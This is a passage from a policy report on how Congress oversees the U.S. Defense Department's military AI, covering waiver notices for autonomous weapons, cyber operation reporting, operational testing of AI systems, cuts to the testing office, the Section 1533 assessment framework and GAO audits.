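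Senior officials normally review such a weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. A second approval is required before its use in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

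Congress has added three reporting requirements in successive years. Basumallik and colleagues describe these additions as a gradual effort to learn how DOD applies and changes the directive.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 NDAA | DOD changes the directive | Briefing within 30 days | The change and the reasons for it |
| FY2025 NDAA | None; the report is annual | Every year through December 31, 2029 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver |
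| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | DOD waives the directive | Written notice within 30 days | The reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology, and how long DOD expects the waiver to last |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though DOD can add a classified annex. The unclassified part must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, but DOD could describe the weapon so broadly that an uncleared reader learns little.

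If the deputy secretary waived the review for an autonomous drone on March 1 and expected the waiver to last six months, forces could use the drone on March 2, but DOD would have until March 31 to notify the committees. If DOD extended the waiver in September, section 1061 would not require it to tell them. The annual report might not help, since it could omit waivers from earlier years, as Basumallik and colleagues warn. They suggest requiring a notice whenever DOD extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

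The notice also leaves out some of the most useful technical facts. A review would examine how well the drone distinguishes targets and what happens if it loses contact with its operator. If the deputy secretary waives the review, DOD may never produce evidence on either point, and section 1061 does not require DOD to say what testing it skipped. A committee that receives a notice should ask for that information immediately.

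Many military AI systems fall outside these duties. Maven helps people find targets but does not attack the targets itself, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon. The 2023 version of the directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. DOD does not need a waiver for an exempt weapon, so the committees would receive no notice about it.

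The directive may change soon, if it has not already. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. If DOD met that deadline, the FY2024 law required a briefing for the committees by early October. Annual reviews could make these briefings more frequent, but a briefing is due only if DOD changes the text. DOD could also apply the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more loosely without changing it, and the committees would then have to infer the change from the annual list of approved weapons.

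### Cyber operations and cyber weapons

The reporting duties for cyber operations are older and have much shorter deadlines. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Section 396 sets the same deadline after the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon. It also requires quarterly notice of the combined results of legal reviews of such weapons. Under section 484, DOD must brief the committees every quarter on all offensive cyber operations and significant defensive ones.

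An operation is sensitive under section 395 if it targets a foreign country or terrorist organization and carries at least a medium risk of certain consequences, such as unintended damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary can also treat other operations as sensitive. But the rule applies only if US forces are not in hostilities with the target or the government has not publicly acknowledged the hostilities. An operation against an enemy in an open war would therefore not require notice under section 395, though the use of a cyber weapon could still require it under section 396. Both sections exempt covert actions, as well as training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

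| | Autonomous weapons | Cyber operations and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fast notice | Within 30 days of a waiver | Within 48 hours of a sensitive operation or the use of a cyber weapon |
| Regular reporting | Annual report on approvals and deployments | Quarterly briefings on operations and quarterly results of legal reviews |
| Does each use trigger a notice? | No | Yes, if it meets the definitions |

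Much of the difference is in what triggers the notice. The cyber rules require notice to Congress of operations that have just happened, while the rules for autonomous weapons concern permission to develop and deploy them. A committee might learn within two days that US forces had disabled a foreign air defense network with malicious code, but have to wait for the annual report to learn that DOD had deployed an autonomous drone, and hear nothing about individual strikes. Notice of every strike might be impractical in a war with thousands of them, but notice of the first use of each new autonomous weapon would be easier to manage. The committees would then know when to start asking about its performance in the field.

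The cyber rules have a weakness that matters for AI. The duty to notify depends on an operation's target, risk and legal status, regardless of the software involved, so DOD could satisfy the 48-hour rule without mentioning that an AI agent chose which computers to attack. The quarterly results of legal reviews would show whether military lawyers approved a cyber weapon but not how often it spreads to the wrong network. The quarterly briefings are the best occasion for legislators to ask about both, because they cover operations too minor for a 48-hour notice.

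### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Most reporting duties concern existing systems, but Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA directs DOD to plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The law created an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its other members include the second-highest officers of the military services and the head of CDAO.

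By January 31, 2027, the deputy secretary must report the steering committee's findings to the defense committees. The committee has to:

- propose a policy for evaluating and adopting advanced AI and reducing its risks
- forecast how the technology will develop and how adversaries will use it
- analyze how advanced AI would affect DOD's networks and commanders
- assess whether people could override the AI through technical or other controls
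- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that DOD would need

This is an ambitious list for a group that has to meet only once every three months and that Congress gave no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might have met only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its members, who already have full-time jobs, will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who might write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

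As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether DOD had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline or whether the committee had met. DOD had no duty to announce either event, so the lack of public material is only weak evidence of delay. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on DOD's plans.

Congress could have avoided this uncertainty by adding a brief notice requirement. Section 1533 of the same act, which sets up a team to assess DOD's AI models, requires a briefing within 30 days of important milestones. Without a similar rule for the steering committee, Congress could find out in late January that DOD had barely started. The steering committee lasts until December 31, 2027, but the law requires nothing specific from it in the 11 months after the report. If the report is thin, the defense committees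 will have to demand a better one.

### Budget documents and explanatory statements

DOD also gives Congress technical information with its annual budget request, which includes thousands of pages of justification. For each research program, these pages typically describe the planned work, the main milestones, and the cost in the past, current and coming years. Details of secret programs go into classified volumes.

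AI is hard to find in these documents because DOD often buys it as part of something else. A $200 million request for a drone might include $8 million for software that recognizes targets, described only as a "mission system upgrade". Delays are easier to find. If a field test was scheduled for 2026 in last year's request and for 2027 in this year's, an aide with no inside knowledge can ask what went wrong.

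The appropriations committees respond to the budget request with a bill and an explanatory statement, which contains detailed funding tables and instructions to DOD. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* acknowledges "modest improvement" in how promptly the executive branch sent important details of its request. The committee also complains that DOD asked for authority to sign some multiyear contracts only in a budget correction, months after the official request. It added several new budget and reporting requirements to get details sooner.

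In the same statement, the committee objects to DOD's request to fund many core programs through one-time spending outside the annual appropriations bill, including $43 billion for munitions contracts. Its main concern was that one-time money is unreliable, but the practice could also reduce oversight. When a program needs money every year, its managers have to justify it every year, and the committee can attach new questions to each bill. Managers who receive several years' money at once have less reason to answer promptly.

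### Withholding money until a report arrives

Reporting duties rarely carry a penalty, so Congress sometimes withholds part of a budget until DOD complies. The FY2026 NDAA withheld a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats, CBS News reported. DOD also had to deliver overdue reports, including one on lessons from the war in Ukraine.

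The pressure seems to have worked at least in part. The Washington Times (2025) reported on December 17, the day before the bill became law, that Hegseth was to give the committees the video that day. But the strikes had also drawn intense public interest, so the travel money may not have been decisive. The video was also easy to provide because it already existed, whereas DOD can't as quickly hand over an evaluation of an AI system that nobody has done.

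Withholding travel money is convenient because it annoys senior officials without depriving troops of equipment. Congress can also withhold money from the program it wants to know about. Section 1509 of the FY2026 NDAA limits funds for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, DOD's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The limit applies until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Withholding program money gives the program's own managers a reason to finish the report, but it is riskier because members who support a program may be reluctant to delay it over a late report.

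Withholding money can push DOD to submit a report, but it does less to ensure that the report is good. If the law requires only a report on an AI system's performance, a vague one may be enough to release the funds. Congress could require more by listing the figures it wants, such as the false-alarm rate in each type of terrain, and releasing the money only after the committees confirm that the report includes them.

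### The number of reports and how late they are

Congress gave DOD 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020, according to DOD data published by GAO. Some requirements call for a briefing instead of a written report, and some recur, so the total workload in any year differs from the number of new requirements.

Reports are often late, but nobody knows how often. Officials told GAO that DOD did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in the figures varied with its leadership's priorities. The records it did have were unreliable because the tracking system could show a report as overdue after Congress had received it. The legislative affairs office would not close an entry without a copy of the cover letter and rejected other proof, such as a courier's receipt. The many reporting requirements with no fixed due date were also hard to monitor.

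GAO recommended that DOD set goals for the process and collect the data to measure them. DOD agreed in 2022 but had given no update by February 2024, according to the web page for GAO's *Defense Management*. Without such data, it is hard to judge DOD's complaint that it has to write too many reports or Congress's complaint that they come too late.

Both complaints are probably justified. Delay is especially harmful to a report on an AI model. If DOD takes five months to assign the duty, three to write the report and two to clear it, the committee will read about a model that is at least ten months old and that DOD may no longer use. But Congress contributes to the problem by adding requirements faster than it removes them. An office that has to answer 40 questions, most of which no member will read about, has less time for the important one. Basumallik and colleagues, who generally favor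 more reporting on AI, also advise Congress to consider how much staff time the reporting takes.

### Reports drafted by AI

DOD has started to use AI for this workload. On June 12, 2026, Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, described loading "all the papers" into an AI tool and having it draft a report for Congress. He said this took five hours instead of 200, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Two months earlier, another official, Jacob Glassman, said he had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a required report. He said the team told him a week later that it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not identify the report.

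Michael was giving an example at a public event and offered no data on how many reports DOD had written this way. Even if the saving is typical, most of the delay would remain, because two hundred hours is five weeks of work for one person, while assigning a report could take three to six months. The tools might save more time if DOD also used them to find new duties in legislation, since staff did that line by line.

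Accuracy is the larger concern. Ars Technica could not determine how DOD checks the drafts. It noted that the consulting firm KPMG had recently withdrawn a report on business uses of AI that contained numerous AI-generated errors. If a report makes 100 factual claims and a person needs ten minutes to check each against its source, the work takes almost 17 hours, more than three times as long as Michael's whole process.

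An AI tool that summarizes DOD's existing papers will reproduce their gaps, and even a careful reader who checks each sentence against those papers will miss them. An engineer who spends weeks on a report may notice that nobody tested the system at night. The engineer can also answer questions about the report later, which someone who spent an afternoon editing a draft may be unable to do.

There is still a good case for using the tools, which could free specialists from writing routine background to concentrate on test data. If reports really are 40 times cheaper to draft, DOD has less reason to object when Congress asks for quarterly figures instead of annual ones. Committees could reasonably ask DOD to identify which parts of a report AI drafted and to include the source papers.

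### What the FY2027 defense bill would add

The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA would both give Congress more influence over military AI, in different ways. The House version would give DOD a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would need procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. According to Basumallik and colleagues, both versions also have provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within DOD.

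The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. It would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic they used to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a central repository of data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Much of the text came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

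The repository could fill a serious gap, because few of the duties described above require anyone to tell Congress what went wrong. Most cover policies, approvals and plans. Reports of near misses are particularly valuable because near misses are usually more common than accidents and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If a drone twice locks onto an ambulance and an operator stops it both times, there is no accident to investigate, but anyone who reads both entries will see that the error recurred.

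The repository would work only if people report incidents to it. Operators may not report an incident that could embarrass them or delay a program they like, so a unit with few entries may have left incidents out. The repository should also record how often forces use each system, because 12 failures in 400 uses is a rate of 3%, while 12 in 40,000 is 0.03%. Since DOD would run the repository, Congress would benefit only if the final law gave the committees access or required regular summaries.

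Writing the review into law would have a more immediate effect. DOD can currently change or waive the directive by itself. A statute would put the review outside the authority of the board that Hegseth set up in January. But the Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would survive. Section 1061 will still be needed if waivers remain possible, and DOD may press for an exception for urgent needs if they do not.

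*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate version contains many other reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The travel restrictions evidently repeat last year's approach to Hegseth's travel.

None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and the House attached a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to take up its own version, but it needed 60 votes to do so (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *FY2027 NDAA*).

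Later evidence suggests that the bill was still unfinished. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying both armed services committees on October 6, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans of the Senate's November 15 draft defense appropriations bill for the same year, cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number instead of as a law. Appropriations were also unsettled, as Coons pointed out in late November (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

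A December finish would not be unusual, since the FY2026 act became law on December 18. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. The new House, with its Democratic majority, would have to start again. The duties in earlier NDAAs would remain in force, so DOD would still have to send Congress its waiver notices and annual reports on autonomous weapons, and the steering committee's report four weeks later.

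## Weapons tests and other required technical assessments

Most of the reports that DOD owes Congress describe plans, approvals and costs, but reports on weapons tests contain measurements. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, while evaluators record how often it works, where it fails and which conditions the test did not cover. These facts, which a briefer can easily leave out, make test reports the most technical information that Congress regularly receives.

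Congress created DOD's testing office (DOT&E) in 1983 after poor testing had let faulty weapons reach the troops. One was the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, as Senator Warren's office (2026) recalled in an August letter to Hegseth. The office's statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes it independent of the officials who buy weapons. Its director can go straight to the secretary of defense, see any DOD record the job requires and send observers to any operational test. The director must also answer requests from any congressional committee for information about operational testing. The October 2025 memo on contacts with Congress may slow an answer, but it can't override this statutory duty.

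### From the oversight list to a report

A program first has to get onto the testing office's oversight list. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that a program can qualify because of its cost, because Congress or DOD's leaders take a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. AI software may not qualify on cost, since it is cheap compared with a ship, but committees can help a program qualify by showing interest in it. The report has separate entries for the F-35 fighter and dozens of other systems but none for Maven, although the office may oversee programs that it does not describe there.

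The military service's own test agency plans the test, which cannot consist only of a computer simulation. Under the law in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, testing of a major program cannot start until the director has approved the plan in writing. In fiscal year 2025, the director's office approved 87 test plans and rejected one because it lacked the money to check the simulations it relied on. The contractor's employees cannot help conduct the required test unless they would also operate or maintain the system in combat.

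The testing office then analyzes the results and writes its own report. The office must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" means the system can do its job, and "suitable" means it is reliable, safe and practical for troops to use. The defense committees must receive the report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary. The secretary can attach comments but cannot edit the report.

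DOD may not make the final decision to go beyond a small initial production run until the committees have the report. The office cannot shut down a program, as CNN noted, even if its report is bad. It influences programs by telling Congress about a weapon's faults before DOD commits most of the money. That warning can still come late, because DOD can start using a system before the production decision. The report is then due "as soon as practicable" afterward, when troops may already depend on the system.

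Each year by January 31, the director must also send Congress a summary of all operational testing, including any waivers of test requirements. Congress removed this report's expiration date in 2021, so its legal basis is more secure than that of the reports on special access programs. The latest report is dated March 2026, at least a month after the deadline.

That report shows how frank the office can be. The office judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years it had found 53% of systems effective, but with only 11 systems the difference could easily be due to chance. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, the office lacked the data for at least one of its usual judgments. One common reason it gave for inadequate testing was that the tested system differed from the one troops would use. With AI, that can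 happen whenever a developer updates the software.

### What a test of an AI system has to cover

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test systems that use AI, including those in special access programs. Developers use one set of examples to train a model, another to tune it and a third to check the finished version. The manual's most important safeguard is an additional, independent test set that shares no examples with the other three and that testers keep from the developers. A model can score well on familiar pictures because it has learned their quirks, such as the look of one test range, and an independent set makes this easier to detect.

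The independent set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs. For a detector of missile launchers, that might mean snow, a new kind of camouflage and a camera with a dirty lens.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the model both by itself and as part of the complete system, including the people who use it. They must assess how quickly the system responds, how much work it can handle, how well people can interpret its decisions and what happens when it makes a mistake. If one in ten of a detector's alarms is false and operators have four seconds to check each alarm, testing the software alone would measure the share of false alarms but not how many of them the operators catch.

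Rare errors are hard to measure because testing for them takes many trials. If a system has a probability *p* of making a serious mistake in each trial, its chance of making none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. So if a committee wants 95% confidence that a drone mistakes an ambulance for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters, the testers need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. They can run 3,000 recorded images through a model quickly, but 3,000 live encounters would take 300 days at ten flights a day with one encounter per flight.

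A report of "no failures in testing" means little without the number of trials. A system that completes 30 test flights without a failure could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DOD planned to add these once testing methods had matured. Its procedures therefore do not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the language models on DOD's classified networks. Chatbots are harder to score than detectors, whose answers are either right or wrong, because a summary of an intelligence file can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important information. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the department's office for earlier-stage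 testing, also describes the necessary tools as "still emerging".

### Updates and retraining

A test result applies to the version tested. The manual warns that training a model several times on the same data can produce different models, so even repeating the original training exactly may not reproduce the tested behavior. New data can change that behavior much more.

The hypothetical detector that found 95% of launchers would find 891 of 900 in clear weather and 59 of 100 under snow. Suppose its developers retrain it with more pictures of snow. The new version finds 90 of 100 under snow but only 864 of 900 in clear weather. Its overall score rises slightly, to 95.4%, and a briefer could fairly call it an improvement. But a unit in the desert now has a detector that misses 36 of every 900 launchers, four times the 9 recorded in the test report.

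Test results can also go out of date even if the model isn't retrained. Engineers may compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, a change the manual tells testers to consider. The enemy may start using decoys. For these reasons, the manual calls for testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after troops begin using it.

DOD's target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release makes it difficult to test each one thoroughly. At ten flights a day, testers could complete 300 in that time. Even if the system made no mistakes, those flights would rule out only error rates above about 1%. Testers could save time by repeating only the tests whose results an update might affect, but with a neural network it is hard to know which those are.

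A committee can ask which version the office tested, which version is in service and how both scored on the same independent data. The manual calls for the independent data set to grow over time, so the answer should give results for the old and new examples separately. Otherwise a score could rise only because the added examples were easier.

Congress created an alternative testing pathway in Section 218 of the FY2026 NDAA that could help with software updates but weaken reporting. It covers acquisition programs "relating to software and covered hardware" that begin on or after December 18, 2025, and others that the secretary selects. These programs do not have to complete the initial operational test that normally precedes full production. Instead, the services must continuously collect data from prototypes and systems in use.

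For programs on its oversight list, the testing office gets unrestricted access to the raw data but cannot require a particular test plan or approve tests in advance. Continuous data should suit AI better than one large test, because evaluators could see whether an update had made a model worse. But without the initial test, Congress may never receive the detailed report that normally follows it. The law requires only a summary in the testing office's annual report and, by December 2028, a DOD report on how the pathway is working. The arrangement also depends on the office having enough staff to analyze data continuously.

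### The cuts to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to end contractor support within seven days and cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the positions were filled. In his memo, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

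The office later recovered some of its staff, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorized civilian positions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The group that assesses cyber defenses fell from 10 positions to 5 and then returned to 9, while the group for land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and then rose to 5. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had also closed a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies. The office wrote in its annual report that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics.

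The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found reasons other than staff cuts for some of the removals. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload per person still rose, from about two programs per authorized civilian before the cuts to almost six when staffing was lowest, then fell to just under four by January 2026. These ratios are rough because not every civilian assesses programs.

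The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the office's raw test data under contract. When work on the contract stopped, evaluators had trouble getting the data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee secret programs.

GAO reported on June 30, 2026, that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff who assess weapons said they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls, which reports to Congress could not reveal because nobody had recorded them.

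Some of this evidence comes from people with an interest in restoring their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an unrecorded fault because of the cuts. It may be too early to find one. But the staffing figures and interrupted data access do not depend on the staff's opinions, and they make the warning plausible. DOD's case is harder to check. Congress ordered a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but Defense News reported that DOD had not submitted it by May 2026.

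GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for buying new systems that skips some usual steps. Congress had given the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. Staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational tests. If a committee sees no test report for a middle-tier program, the program may never have been on the list, rather than being too new to have a report.

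GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the office needs a government-run data repository and more secure rooms. Congress had already required the secretary, in the FY2026 NDAA, to request enough funding for the office to do its job. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that the administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027.

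### The end of public reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. To use the official collection, readers now need a Common Access Card, which DOD issues to its personnel and some contractors. By August, when the removal became widely known, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were asking Hegseth to restore the reports.

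DOD argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses, Responsible Statecraft reported. The risk is real, and language models make this easier. But the argument is much weaker for the old reports than for future ones. Foreign governments have had 25 years to download the old reports, many were still available at their direct web addresses on August 17, and POGO has posted copies. DOD would not clarify whether it will publish the next report.

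The removal may also be illegal. POGO pointed to a law that requires DOD to post reports to Congress on a public website. A separate rule requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Congress added the words about controls in 2022, after DOD considered restricting the reports with a label for sensitive but unclassified information.

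The director must still send Congress the annual report, the full reports on major programs and answers to its questions. The office also prepares a classified annual assessment of missile defense and, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's request, has completed a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. But journalists and outside specialists used the public reports to find problems and raise them with members. The classified reports cannot replace that help, because members may not show them to an engineer without a security clearance.

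If DOD keeps the next annual report, due on January 31, 2027, off the public website, a congressional committee could solve much of this problem by publishing the uncontrolled version that the law entitles it to receive. This would work only if that version contained useful figures, and the office could respond to the security concern by moving more of them into a classified volume.

### Section 1533 and the 500-user threshold

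Most AI systems never get onto the testing office's list, so Congress has ordered a separate assessment of DOD's AI. Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework that sets performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and periods for validating models. DOD must then use it to assess all its "major" AI systems.

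| Step | Deadline | Latest date for the briefing if DOD meets the deadline exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team | June 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 |
| Choose lead organizations for different uses of AI | January 1, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| Complete the framework | June 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Assess the major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | January 31, 2028 |

The briefings give the defense committees regular chances to ask questions, but the law's wording has two weaknesses. Each briefing is due within 30 days after DOD completes a step, so if DOD never finishes the framework, it never has to brief the committees on it. The briefings also have to cover only the "status" of the work, so DOD could report in January 2028 that it had assessed 60 systems without naming the six that did worst. The law doesn't require a written report to Congress until after the team disbands at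 the end of 2030, and that report would cover the activities of the team's successor. The committees will need to ask for the assessment results if they want them.

The schedule is slow for AI, since DOD has more than two years from the law's passage to complete the assessments and may replace its language models several times in that period. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress also set no minimum performance standards and left important terms, such as "governance structures", undefined. They think some of this flexibility is justified because a threshold written into law could quickly become outdated. The validation periods in the framework could help if the team gives each assessment an expiration date or ends its validity when the model changes. The law does not require either, and it sets no date for a second round.

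Independence is also a concern because the head of CDAO leads the team, and CDAO runs some of the systems that DOD will have to assess. The law gives the assessors nothing like the testing director's separation from the officials who buy and promote weapons. It also lets DOD meet the framework's requirements with assessments by other federal agencies, which could bring in outside judgment or just save work.

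The definition of a major system may exclude the ones that matter most. A system has to meet all of these conditions:

- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm
- at least 500 DOD users use it each year
- it supports military operations, training, planning or other departmental functions

Systems used only for research, development or testing, and not yet deployed, do not count.

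GenAI.mil easily passes the user test, but an AI agent that 12 specialists use to break into foreign networks does not, even though a mistake could shut down a hospital. The law does not define a user, so a targeting tool with 40 operators would also fail unless DOD counted everyone who relies on its output, which might be 4,000 people. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people, and they advise Congress to ask how DOD will assess those systems.

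The 500-user threshold keeps the task manageable, since DOD cannot study every spreadsheet assistant in depth, and it covers widely used tools, in which a small flaw can do a lot of damage. But the number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a weapon is. Congress could keep the threshold for office software and add any system that selects targets, attacks networks or controls a weapon, however few people use it. Excluding undeployed systems has a similar drawback, because the best time to learn about a serious fault is before deployment.

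### The nuclear stockpile assessment

The annual assessment of US nuclear weapons is a model for getting specialists' judgment to Congress without letting senior officials rewrite it. Every year, the heads of the three national security laboratories assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type of warhead they are responsible for. The commander of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, also assesses the weapons' military effectiveness. Section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, long required these assessments. Congress moved the requirement to section 6117 of title 10 in December 2025.

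Each laboratory head must set up a red team to challenge the assessment, and the team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. In the report, the head must summarize and discuss the red team's findings, state whether an underground nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem, and identify anything that made it harder to judge the weapons accurately. Under a similar rule for AI programs, an evaluator who lost access to test data for two months would have to disclose it.

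The reports go to the secretaries of defense and energy by December 1. The secretaries must send each report to the president "without change" by February 1, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. They can add their own comments and conclusions. The president must forward everything to Congress by March 15 and can also add comments. The "without change" requirement applies to the secretaries, but the president has to forward what they sent, so the laboratory heads' text should reach Congress unaltered. If the president misses the deadline, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defense committees by March 30.

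| | Operational test report | Section 1533 assessment | Nuclear stockpile assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the judgment | Testing office | DOD, with a framework from a team led by CDAO | Laboratory heads and the commander of Strategic Command |
| What Congress must receive | The full report | Briefings on progress | The full reports, in classified form |
| Protection from editing | Identical text for the secretary and the committees | None specified | Secretaries must pass the reports on "without change" |
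| Timing | Normally before full production | First round by January 1, 2028 | Every year |

The rule protects a report only after the laboratory head submits it, so it doesn't prevent pressure during drafting. Congress receives the red team's criticism in a summary written by the person the team criticized. Because the submission is classified, few people outside government can check it. Still, a secretary who disagrees must do so in separate comments, so Congress learns of the dispute. In the A-12 case, by contrast, Betti left Christle's estimate out of his memo to Cheney.

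Congress could apply the same procedure to AI by requiring a named evaluator to judge each high-risk system, with a red team from another organization. The annual schedule would be harder to copy, because there are few types of warhead and they change slowly, while DOD has hundreds of AI use cases and may replace a model within months. Each report would have to identify the version evaluated, and a major update would require a new report. With the testing office at its present size, this would be realistic only for a short list of systems, starting with those that choose targets.

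## Audits by the Government Accountability Office

The testing office and CDAO are part of DOD, whose systems they assess. GAO works for Congress, and its auditors decide which records to request and which officials to question, so DOD has less control over an audit than over a briefing. But audits are slow, and GAO's published work on military AI is mostly about how DOD manages the technology, with little about how well particular models work.

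### How an audit starts

Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows either chamber of Congress to order a GAO evaluation, a committee to request one on a program within its jurisdiction, and the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to start one independently. GAO used the comptroller general's own authority for a report on AI in government, citing the importance of the subject.

GAO receives more requests than it can handle at once, so it ranks them. Mandates come first, then requests from party leaders, committee chairs and ranking members, then requests from other members. An instruction in a committee report counts as a mandate, although it is not law. A committee can therefore give an audit top priority by adding a paragraph to the report on its defense bill. Both of GAO's 2022 reports on military AI, its 2023 report on the AI workforce and its October 2026 report on responsible AI began this way.

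Another advantage of mandates is that GAO releases the resulting reports to Congress and the public immediately, while a member who requests an audit can delay publication for up to 30 days.

Before collecting information, GAO usually sends the agency a letter describing the subject and the main questions. It expects an opening meeting within 14 days, according to its rules for agencies (GAO, 2019). The auditors then collect records, interview officials and hold a closing meeting to check their facts. The agency normally gets seven to 30 days to comment on a draft.

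By law, the agency cannot delay the report by failing to comment. If its comments lead GAO to make a significant change to a finding, the final report must disclose the change and the reason. If DOD persuaded GAO to replace an error rate with a vaguer statement, Congress would learn of the change, whereas it would not if DOD's own reviewers had softened a DOD report.

### Getting records, and what happens when an agency refuses

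Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their duties, activities and finances. The section has no general exception for classified records. GAO must protect them as carefully as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as agency employees.

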